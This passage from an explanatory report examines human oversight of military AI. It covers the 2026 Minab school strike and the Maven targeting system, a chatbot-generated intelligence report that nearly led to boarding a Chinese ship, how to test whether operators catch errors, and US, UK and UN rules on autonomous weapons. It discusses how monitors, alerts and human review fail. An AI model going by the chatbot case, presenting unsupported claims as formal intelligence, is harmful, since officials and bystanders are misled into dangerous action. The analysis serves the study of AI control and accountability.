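None of the systems is known to have warned its operators that a specific identification was probably wrong. Gettysburg's "unknown" label came closest. In both the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, a signal from a friendly aircraft was missing because of broken equipment, which made the aircraft look more like an enemy. Modern classifiers could make the same mistake if developers train them on data in which friendly transponders nearly always work.

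The cases support the experimental finding that people need some independent basis for correcting a machine, but they can't show how often people succeed in doing so. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in 2003, two of which hit friendly aircraft. Those two hits are 18% of launches, but only about 1 in 20,000 of the sorties that the Defense Science Board counted. Even if the launches were independent, two hits in 11 would be compatible with a long-run rate from about 2% to 52%.

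Neither figure is a catch rate, because calculating one requires knowing how many wrong identifications crews stopped. Shootdowns lead to public inquiries, but a crew that looks again and holds fire may leave no public record. Petrov's case, which became famous because he was right, has the opposite bias. He told the BBC that his colleagues, who were all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm. Finding out how typical he was would require the records of the other Soviet false alarms, including the names of the officers who passed them on.

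## What happened to the warning signs in the 2026 Iran war?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab that US records still listed as a military site. An intelligence analyst had noted years earlier that the site had changed, but the note never reached the people who planned the strikes. Commanders also reportedly set aside alerts that their target data were out of date. That spring, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo, but officials found the mistake just in time.

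Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN. Many other outlets have repeated these accounts, but that doesn't confirm them.

### The strike and its death toll

The missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school at about 10:45 a.m., according to the provincial governor, cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The United States and Israel had begun bombing roughly an hour earlier. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds. The Trump administration at first blamed Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, citing Bloomberg, reports that some Pentagon staff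 knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

Counts of the dead from the school strike differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175 in March. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Amnesty International counted 156 people, 120 of them children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Berliner Zeitung cites a UN fact-finding mission's estimate of more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children, and Bloomberg's own count of 123 children. Amnesty, the UN mission and Bloomberg therefore roughly agree on the number of children, while the Iranian figure is about 40% higher. The US government had not confirmed any toll when Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into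 deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) appeared in March.

### A record that nobody corrected

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013. By 2016, according to Straight Arrow News, they show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance for the school. Berliner Zeitung reports that a football pitch, play areas and rows where pupils lined up were visible from above.

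An American analyst noticed these changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Straight Arrow News's summary of CNN's reporting credits an analyst, as Bloomberg does, while Aydogan's summary says a surveillance tool picked up the changes. Both summaries say the information never reached the database.

The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times, but that nobody updated its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

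The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the planners' imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the fence appeared, so even those images should have shown that the school was separate. More recent images might have helped, but somebody would also have had to compare them with older ones or ask what the fence meant. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would probably not have prompted that question, since nothing in such a picture is unusual.

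### Alerts about old data

In July 2026, CNN reported a second warning. Three people familiar with the matter said the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts for old information that users needed to verify again. According to Aydogan's summary, commanders set these alerts aside to move quickly. Two of the sources told CNN that this decision directly contributed to the strike on the school.

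Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts could not update every record in time, so they began with mobile and higher-threat sites and left many fixed ones unverified. That order makes sense for tracking targets that move, but it can miss a fixed building whose use has changed, because the outdated record still looks complete.

An alert based on a record's age is easy to build, but it may flag so many records that a commander learns little about any one of them. Suppose the alert flagged 600 of 1,000 target records, and 6 of those 600 were wrong. (These numbers are invented because nobody has published the real ones.) Only 1% of the alerts would then point to a wrong record. At 15 minutes each, as in the earlier targeting example, ten analysts could check all 600 in about two working days, although checks that needed new satellite images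 would take longer.

With the invented losses in the earlier referral rule, a 1% chance that a building on an old record had become a school was enough to justify a referral. Commanders could also have postponed strikes on unverified buildings until someone had checked them. Delay reduces the advantage of surprise in a first attack, but a building can't move as a mobile missile launcher can.

### What the reviewers had in common

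The site went through several stages of human review. Berliner Zeitung, relaying Bloomberg, says that about three dozen people took part before the first missile launched, including intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers and commanders. Lawyers examined whether the target was legitimate, and specialists estimated the likely civilian harm. The responsible commander had to say whether there was enough intelligence and whether the precautions to protect civilians were adequate. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Pentagon's investigators found that the answer to both questions was yes.

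If 36 people had each had an independent 10% chance of noticing the error, the chance that at least one would notice it would have been about 98%. But Berliner Zeitung points out that not all of them checked what the building was. Many probably took the database's label as given and reviewed something else, such as the choice of weapon. The investigators reportedly found high confidence in the label at every stage. A lawyer who assumes a building is a Revolutionary Guard facility can correctly conclude that the law permits attacking such a facility, and so approve an attack on a school.

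The New Indian Express reports that the collapse of diplomatic talks left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets, work that would normally have taken much longer. Maven Smart System cut much of the work of preparing a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes. The military used this speed to strike more targets, though the saved hours could in principle have gone into checking individual ones. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

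The Pentagon had also cut the staff who worked on preventing and assessing civilian harm. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that around 200 people once did this work and that the administration eliminated about 90% of it. At Central Command, which ran the operation, the team shrank from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a handful of posts. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, which Berliner Zeitung attributes both to the cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of the planning. The team's review was not compulsory but had become routine in recent years.

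Bloomberg leaves open whether the team would have prevented the strike. Unlike most of the other reviewers, it would have asked who lived, worked or studied near the target. The school operated openly, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up. But a full team might still not have had enough time. With three 12-hour days to review 1,000 targets, ten people would have had about 22 minutes for each target, and one person would have had about two.

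### Whether Maven was to blame

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published less than three weeks after the strike, blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign said that the compound was probably a "deliberate target", which planners select in advance, from a list that the United States had built over decades. People would then have reviewed it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they would normally have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

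Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software could have examined the images more closely or searched the internet. That is plausible if someone had set it up to do so. But Maven received the same wrong label as the human reviewers, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that it flagged the label as a possible error.

In Bloomberg's account, published in September, Maven played a larger part. The site entered the system with other possible targets and was among those recommended for the first day. Some staff at Central Command relied on Maven to flag outdated or contradictory information, though Bloomberg could not establish why they expected it to. One possible reason is the amount of data in Maven, which draws on more than 150 sources, according to *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). A user could easily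 assume that a system with so much information would flag a contradiction, but the 2019 note was in a tool that the target database could not access.

The assumption affects how a reviewer interprets a missing flag. In the earlier targeting example, 2% of all targets were wrong, but only about 0.4% of unflagged targets were. If the software does not check for the error, an unflagged target still has a 2% chance of being wrong. A reviewer who mistakenly thought the software checked for it would therefore underestimate the risk almost fivefold.

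Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Central Command had told Manson in March that its AI tools assist human experts in a rigorous process.

These accounts are largely compatible. People failed to correct the record, and Maven may have worked as Palantir designed it, but its speed and its users' expectations could still have removed chances for somebody to look again. According to The New Indian Express, nothing reported so far shows that AI chose by itself to strike the school. How much responsibility Palantir and the military each bear depends partly on what trainers and manual writers told users Maven would check. It also depends on whether the alerts CNN described appeared in Maven or only in the platform where staff developed targets, which is unclear from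 both accounts.

### The unpublished inquiry

In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said, according to Fox News. As of late September 2026, the Pentagon had not published the findings. Bloomberg's sources said the investigation had been largely complete for months, but the Pentagon told Reuters it was still going on. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review.

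The UN fact-finding mission, which is not a court, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Berliner Zeitung reports that the mission considered the failure to update and verify the target data more than negligence. The US government rejects this assessment.

Without the Pentagon's report, outsiders cannot check some of the most important details, including whether staff carried out target vetting, an optional process that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official, quoted by The Decoder, considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. If staff did vet the site, the inquiry would need to explain why vetting missed the wrong label.

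### New checks in Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information about civilian activity around targets and strengthened its procedures for updating target information before a strike.

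These changes address the right kind of error because they bring in evidence from outside the old record, such as a report of pupils at a school gate. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If nobody updates an entry after Maven flags it, the same error can recur when a planner next uses that entry, or reach someone who works without Maven.

Neither the military nor Palantir appears to have published a test of the new checks. Zee News reports an unnamed person's claim that the checks have already identified some anomalies, which is a little encouraging but gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. A test could run the software on sites now known to have changed, mixed with many that did not, using only the information available at the time. Minab alone would be a poor test because the developers knew what they had to find.

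Even a good detector might not have changed the outcome on 28 February. If CNN's account is right, commanders under pressure went ahead despite alerts that the data was old. A flag that gives a specific reason, such as "new wall and playground since 2016", would be harder to dismiss than one that gives only the record's age, but someone would still need the time and authority to act on it.

### The Chinese ship

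Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the ship incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air.

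An analyst at Special Operations Command had written the report after asking a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report before sending it out. One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false".

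The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Suppose that officers are 70% confident in a chatbot's unchecked answer but know from experience that 95% of formal reports are right. Putting the answer into a formal report would raise their confidence to 95% without adding any evidence. Their experience was with reports that analysts had researched and checked, so it was a poor guide to the accuracy of a report that a chatbot had largely produced.

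Officials examined the report more closely and discovered the chatbot's role only shortly before the planned boarding. The public accounts do not say who asked for this examination or why. It could have been routine before any boarding, a precaution because the ship was Chinese, or a response to one officer's doubt about the claim. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* says that preparations continued until officials found out that AI had generated the claim, which might suggest that the discovery came before the examination. Ynet's more detailed summary puts the examination first.

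What others can learn from the case depends on how the error was caught. If a label on the report revealed the use of AI, then labels might prevent similar mistakes. If an officer happened to doubt the claim, the next error could easily get through. If a rule required a new review before any action against a Chinese vessel, that rule worked, though very late, without anyone having to detect an unusual input or a low confidence score.

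CNN also could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. It also cites intelligence experts who say that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, with no common standard for verifying the tools' output. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

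### Where each warning stopped

The four steps from a flag to a stopped error help to compare the two cases. The Minab strike needs two columns because the note and the alerts failed at different steps:

| Step | The 2019 note on the school | The alerts about old data | The report on the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system flags the case | An analyst flagged it | The targeting platform flagged it | Nobody has reported an automatic flag |
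| A person notices in time | No, because the tool had no link to the target database | Yes, according to CNN's sources | Officials looked more closely, for unknown reasons |
| The person recognises the error | No | No, as far as anyone has reported | Yes, shortly before the boarding |
| The person can stop the action | Commanders had the authority | Commanders had the authority but went ahead | Yes |

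A more sensitive detector would not have helped with the 2019 note, because the problem had already been detected. It is also not clear that one would have helped with the alerts about old data. Those alerts warned commanders that a record might be wrong, but someone still had to find out what the building had become.

The two errors also arose in different places. At Minab, the false information was in the database before Maven received it, so comparing Maven's output with its input would not have revealed the error. In the ship's case, the chatbot reportedly introduced the error, so a reviewer could check the claim against the original intelligence. Software that checks a chatbot's answers against their sources might have flagged the claim earlier, if the original material was clear enough.

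Differences in attention may partly explain why the outcomes differed. Boarding a Chinese ship was a single, unusual operation with obvious political risks, whereas the school was one entry among more than 1,000. This explanation would fit the earlier evidence that people check less well when they have little time and errors are rare. But two cases can't establish it, especially when nobody knows what prompted the review of the ship report.

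Like the air-defence cases, these two can't show how often warnings succeed, because many errors and corrections never become public. ProPublica cites a count of more than 1,200 civilians killed in Iran by US and Israeli strikes, but no public figure exists for how many died because of mistaken target records.

### Civilian harm in Somalia

Researchers can also ask whether civilian harm changed after the military introduced AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines this question in Somalia. It was published in November by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. Maven arrived at an American special-forces base in Somalia in December 2017, after developers trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after the introduction of AI and finds no evidence that AI reduced it.

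The finding counts against confident claims that better recognition software has made strikes safer. It is much weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so outsiders cannot compare strikes that used it with similar ones that did not. They can only compare the harm before and after Maven arrived, and other changes at about the same time, such as changes in the rules for approving strikes or in where militants operated, could also have affected the harm.

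Some strikes after Maven arrived in December 2017 may not have used it. According to Kraus's review of Katrina Manson's book, special operators in Somalia found the software useless in 2017 and disconnected it.

Total harm could also rise even if the average strike became less harmful. If the number of strikes doubled while the average harm per strike fell by a quarter, total harm would still rise by half. The total is what matters to the civilians affected, and faster targeting can increase it. But an army that wants to know whether the software helps people avoid mistakes would also need to know the average harm per strike. Maven's early models were built to detect people and vehicles, not errors in target records.

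A few strikes have a clearer link to Maven. Airwars describes strikes in Iraq for which Central Command's technology chief publicly acknowledged that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The strikes reportedly killed up to three civilians, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty.

Shabibi also recounts an attack during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but that detection could not show who was inside or whether they were a threat. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second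 review.

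## What makes an intervention effective, and what do military rules require?

Researchers have tested a few ways of helping people act on a flag and stop the error, mostly with volunteers. Other methods have only been proposed. The main US directive on autonomous weapons requires that people be able to exercise judgement over the use of force. But it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors these people stop, and it doesn't cover systems that are not weapons.

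### Turning a flag into a stopped error

Independent evidence probably matters most, though the support for this comes mainly from real cases such as Petrov's, not from trials. People can also mistake reports that agree for reports that are independent. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, the platoon hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. The intercepts may have led the snipers and gunners to expect an enemy, in which case their reports added less evidence than they seemed to. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome.

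Showing the source and age of each piece of data is easy, but the evidence on whether it helps is discouraging. In the Canadian simulation, soldiers who knew that their map was ten seconds old did no better than those who didn't know, and in the Iran war commanders reportedly set aside alerts about old records. Showing a record's age would probably help more if the display also let operators check what has changed, for example with a button that orders a new image.

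Adding a second reader may not prevent errors. Having two people search together did not reduce misses in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, and about three dozen people took part in preparing the Minab strike. Giving the second reader different evidence and hiding the first reader's answer is more promising, but for targeting work this is still only a proposal.

With a safe default, a flagged action waits until someone approves it. In the earlier example of 100 errors, the system flagged 80, and the operator failed to notice 8 of those in time. If actions go ahead unless someone objects, those 8 errors get through. A safe default stops them, which raises the catch rate from about 45% to 53% with the same detector and operator. It also delays some correct strikes. With 49 false alarms per 1,000 targets and the same share unnoticed, about five would be held up.

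Part of the case for protected review time comes from experiments in which forced delays, among other designs, made volunteers rely less on wrong advice. Nobody seems to have published such a test in a targeting cell. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence journal, a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That assumes a single team makes the decisions one after another. Ten teams working in parallel would have over 14 minutes for each decision. A commander can therefore protect review time by adding teams or slowing the flow of targets.

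Authority to refuse is also untested in public research. Formal authority is not enough, since the commanders in the Iran war had it. Giving someone the specific job of raising doubts may help. According to War on the Rocks, British targeting doctrine assigns a legal adviser to consider whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser to consider whether it would be wise.

Training with planted errors has the best experimental support of these measures. In laboratory experiments, people trained this way missed fewer rare objects, but sometimes raised more false alarms. Airports use the method in daily work by inserting pictures of fictitious weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check.

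### When the fallback has to be automatic

Some warnings reach a person who can't respond. A fighter pilot in a hard turn may lose consciousness as blood drains from the brain, and a recorded voice calling "pull up" is then useless. From 2014, the US Air Force equipped F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). It works as follows:

1. The system continually predicts the jet's path and the path of an emergency climb.
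2. It compares these with a stored map of the terrain.
3. If the jet is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.
4. The pilot can override the manoeuvre, and takes back control when it ends.

In 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn over Arizona, and his jet went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but he didn't react until the jet's automatic recovery system had begun to pull it up. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the system's developers credited it with saving more than ten pilots. Calculating a success rate would also require counting the crashes it failed to prevent. The need to intervene is also unusually clear when a jet is diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot.

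Avoiding crashes into terrain suits automation unusually well because terrain is mapped and doesn't move, climbing is nearly always safe, and a needless climb usually wastes only a few seconds. The designers also made the system wait until the last moment to act, so that it would rarely interfere with a pilot who was flying low on purpose.

Holding fire on a building has some of the same advantages, because a planner can usually strike it later. A ship under missile attack cannot wait. If its software holds fire whenever its confidence is low, an attacker can try to lower that confidence. Designers of ship defenses therefore have to choose in advance whether firing at a harmless object or failing to fire at a real missile is the worse mistake, and the right choice may differ between a crowded air corridor and the open ocean.

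### Testing people and system together

Testing a detector and its operators separately can't show what share of errors they catch together, because each affects the other. An army can measure that share by planting known errors in an exercise and counting how many reach a simulated strike. The errors should be of several kinds and about as rare as in real use, and the staff should work at combat pace. The army should also count the correct targets that people wrongly cancel.

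Even a perfect score leaves room for doubt. Suppose that a team stops all 300 of the errors planted in an exercise. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a result is

P(no misses in 300) = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

A team that misses 1 error in 100 has about a 5% chance of getting through the 300-trial exercise without a miss. As a rule of thumb, when n independent trials produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n. For 300 trials, that limit is 1%, and a single miss would raise it to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

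What counts as a trial also matters. If the 300 trials are ordinary targets, of which 2% are wrong, the team has faced only six errors. Even if it stopped all six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%. A unit that has struck 300 targets without a known mistake has therefore learned rather little about its ability to catch mistakes, even if it investigated every strike afterwards.

Most teams will miss some planted errors, so their catch rate needs a confidence interval. Stopping 14 of 20 planted errors gives a catch rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. Stopping 140 of 200 narrows the interval to about 63% to 76%. At a realistic error rate of 2%, planting 200 errors requires 10,000 targets. The strict detector from the earlier example would raise about 650 flags on these targets. Reviewing them would take about 160 hours, or one week for four analysts,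 which is a large but feasible amount of work.

Comparing the catch rate with and without flags takes more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%, a tester needs about 360 errors under each condition, which means 18,000 targets per condition at the 2% error rate. Making errors more common would save time but would probably overstate how well operators catch them.

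These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If ten analysts each see 20 errors, the 200 results partly reflect how good those ten people are. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same analyst, 200 trials provide about as much information as 69 independent ones, and the interval around 70% widens to roughly 59% to 81%. The errors should also vary, because a team that catches 200 errors involving snow-covered ambulances may still miss one involving a school in an old record. Testers also have to repeat the exercise after important updates to the model.

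### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) recounts that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this wording was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the situation. US policy has not required a human in the loop, though many people believe it has. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

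The 2023 text comes close to requiring detection of unfamiliar conditions. A weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or request operator input before continuing. This amounts to an operational design domain (ODD) with a safe default. For weapons that need senior approval, officials must also verify before fielding that someone will monitor changes in the environment, the data inputs and how people use the weapon. Neither rule specifically requires the weapon to flag a single odd object, such as a vehicle half under snow, in otherwise permitted conditions.

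Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive treats an attack on a "specific target group" chosen by an operator as only semi-autonomous, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that might have belonged to the group. The safest reading is that they should break off or ask an operator, which they can do only if their software can detect that the formation no longer exists.

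The requirement for a means to intervene is more explicit. Displays must give clear feedback on the system's status, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon counts as operator-supervised only if its design lets people end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, including when the weapon fails.

Before a weapon is fielded, three senior officials must verify that the displays, training and doctrine "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. This is the closest the directive comes to a test of people and machine together. It doesn't set a share of errors that operators must catch, so a project might pass by demonstrating that operators understand the controls, without counting the errors they stop. Tests must also show that developers can reprogram the system quickly, which helps with corner cases that nobody discovers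 until the weapon is in use.

Two exceptions weaken this senior review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. It also doesn't apply to supervised weapons that defend ships, bases or vehicles by attacking objects instead of people, which is how Patriot and Aegis are usually used. These weapons still need realistic testing, but the senior review mainly covers new kinds of weapon, even though crews operating the exempted kind shot down the friendly aircraft in 2003 and 2024.

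The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it leaves out most decision support. It does cover functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator when those functions are part of a weapon system. It seems not to cover software like Maven Smart System, which recommends targets for many different weapons. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the directive covers AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step military actions.

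### Newer American policies

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until around September 2026, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum applies more widely than the directive, covering all AI that the military and the intelligence agencies adopt. Human Rights Watch (2023) had criticised the directive for not covering the CIA, which has used armed drones.

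The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions. These definitions cover much of what a good safeguard against corner cases would need, but the memorandum leaves testing methods to later documents and doesn't require anyone to prove that corrective action works in practice. It also tells agencies to ensure that no company can switch off or substantially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, so a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault would need to persuade the government to act. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, the memorandum places accountability in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

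The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy emphasizes adoption. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes the strategy's aim of an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". That aim covers decision support as well as weapons, but it only concerns how widely to use AI, so an engineer couldn't work out from it what a system should flag.

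An unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine from April 2026 deals with decision support more directly. Bloomberg reviewed the revision, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes a move from systems in which people initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor. It says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's account and the chapter can both be true, since the chapter is about the future. If the change happens, more people will be "on the loop", monitoring actions that AI initiates.

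Written principles also don't guarantee that projects will follow them. KJZZ reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. A 2021 memo set out six principles for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten officials are too few to represent more than 300 projects. The auditors also found that the office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the principles come from a memo and are not a binding instruction.

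### British rules and the UN talks

The British rules cover more kinds of system. JSP 936, which the UK Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, governs AI throughout defence, including decision support. It implements the ministry's 2022 ethical principles. One requires clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. Another requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, with renewed testing when they move to new contexts. The principles therefore address both intervention and distribution shift, but they don't require proof that people catch a system's errors, or a flag on each unfamiliar input.

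No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that a UN group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's report contains elements for a possible agreement but leaves open whether it would be binding. Drafts from 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The ways to achieve this included limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration, which don't require the weapon to recognise unfamiliar objects.

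The talks concern weapons that can identify and attack targets without human intervention. Prompt Media cautions against confusing these weapons with targeting software such as Lavender and The Gospel, which Israel has used in Gaza to help identify people and places to attack. An agreement based on this distinction would probably not cover most decision-support software, even if a person spends only seconds approving each recommendation.

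In November 2026, the countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide what to do next about autonomous weapons. Nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Decisions require every country's agreement. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that summarises press reports, says the chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol, while the United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding one. The compromise kept the two years but replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate", so the result may not be binding.

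### Where control should lie

Santoro's essay for the Modern War Institute makes the best case for putting control mainly in the design. Santoro argues that if a situation defeats a model trained on extensive operational data, there is little reason to expect a tired person with a few seconds to do better. This is a reply to critics who say that combat is too novel for any model to handle. People would set the balance of risks beforehand and watch during operations for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a drift in the pattern of its attacks.

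This division of labour suits failures that repeat, like those caused by snow, much better than rare ones. If a system's error rate rises from 2% to 6%, the expected number of errors in 50 attacks rises from one to three. But three or more errors would occur about 8% of the time even at the old rate, so a supervisor who saw three couldn't be confident that something was wrong. By then the system would have attacked three wrong targets, and the supervisor would know this only if someone had found out that they were wrong. A single outdated record, as at Minab, produces no drift.

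A War on the Rocks article accepts that existing forms of oversight can't keep up with AI, and proposes using AI to rebuild them. A second AI would act as a "red team", continuously looking for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommended target. It could find precedents or point out that a strike would offend an ally. People would still make decisions that involve competing values. In the article's hypothetical example, no amount of sensor data could settle whether to strike a commander who can lawfully be killed but is in secret contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire.

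This plan is attractive because software can examine a thousand targets without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. But the same false record may mislead both the first AI and the second, and the second could add many false alarms. The article warns of a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. It treats solving such problems as a requirement for the design. That is fair, but nobody has yet shown that a design can meet this requirement.

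Ramos defends human approval as a necessary safeguard, at least in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers judge which from context and intent. He argues that software only compares patterns, and that more data won't give it this judgment. Approval also makes someone answerable. After his platoon fired on the wrong place, Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

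His own story is also the strongest evidence against relying on human approval, since an experienced leader with elite troops and air support still made the wrong decision. He is more willing to accept autonomous weapons in the sky and on the open ocean, where there is less clutter, but the crews in the Patriot, Vincennes and Gettysburg cases shot down the wrong aircraft in those settings. Human approval seems worth keeping when a person can find out something the system doesn't know, but otherwise it mostly serves to identify who is to blame.

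Others want to prohibit some weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and limit other uses to military objectives, which would still allow a gun that shoots down missiles. It worries that a weapon can't reliably tell a fighter from someone who is surrendering or wounded, whom the law protects. Such people are often corner cases in the strict sense, because a soldier may surrender in many ways and few of them will be in the training data. If the weapon has lost contact with its operator, nobody can correct the mistake. A ban also doesn't depend on detectors or operators improving. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Mother Jones, says that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons.

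Her point can also be used against a treaty, because people who build weapons in a workshop may ignore it. Verification would be difficult even among states. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still has to approve each attack. An inspector who examined such a drone might not be able to tell whether its owner would require that approval in a war. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would also not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because people approved the target.
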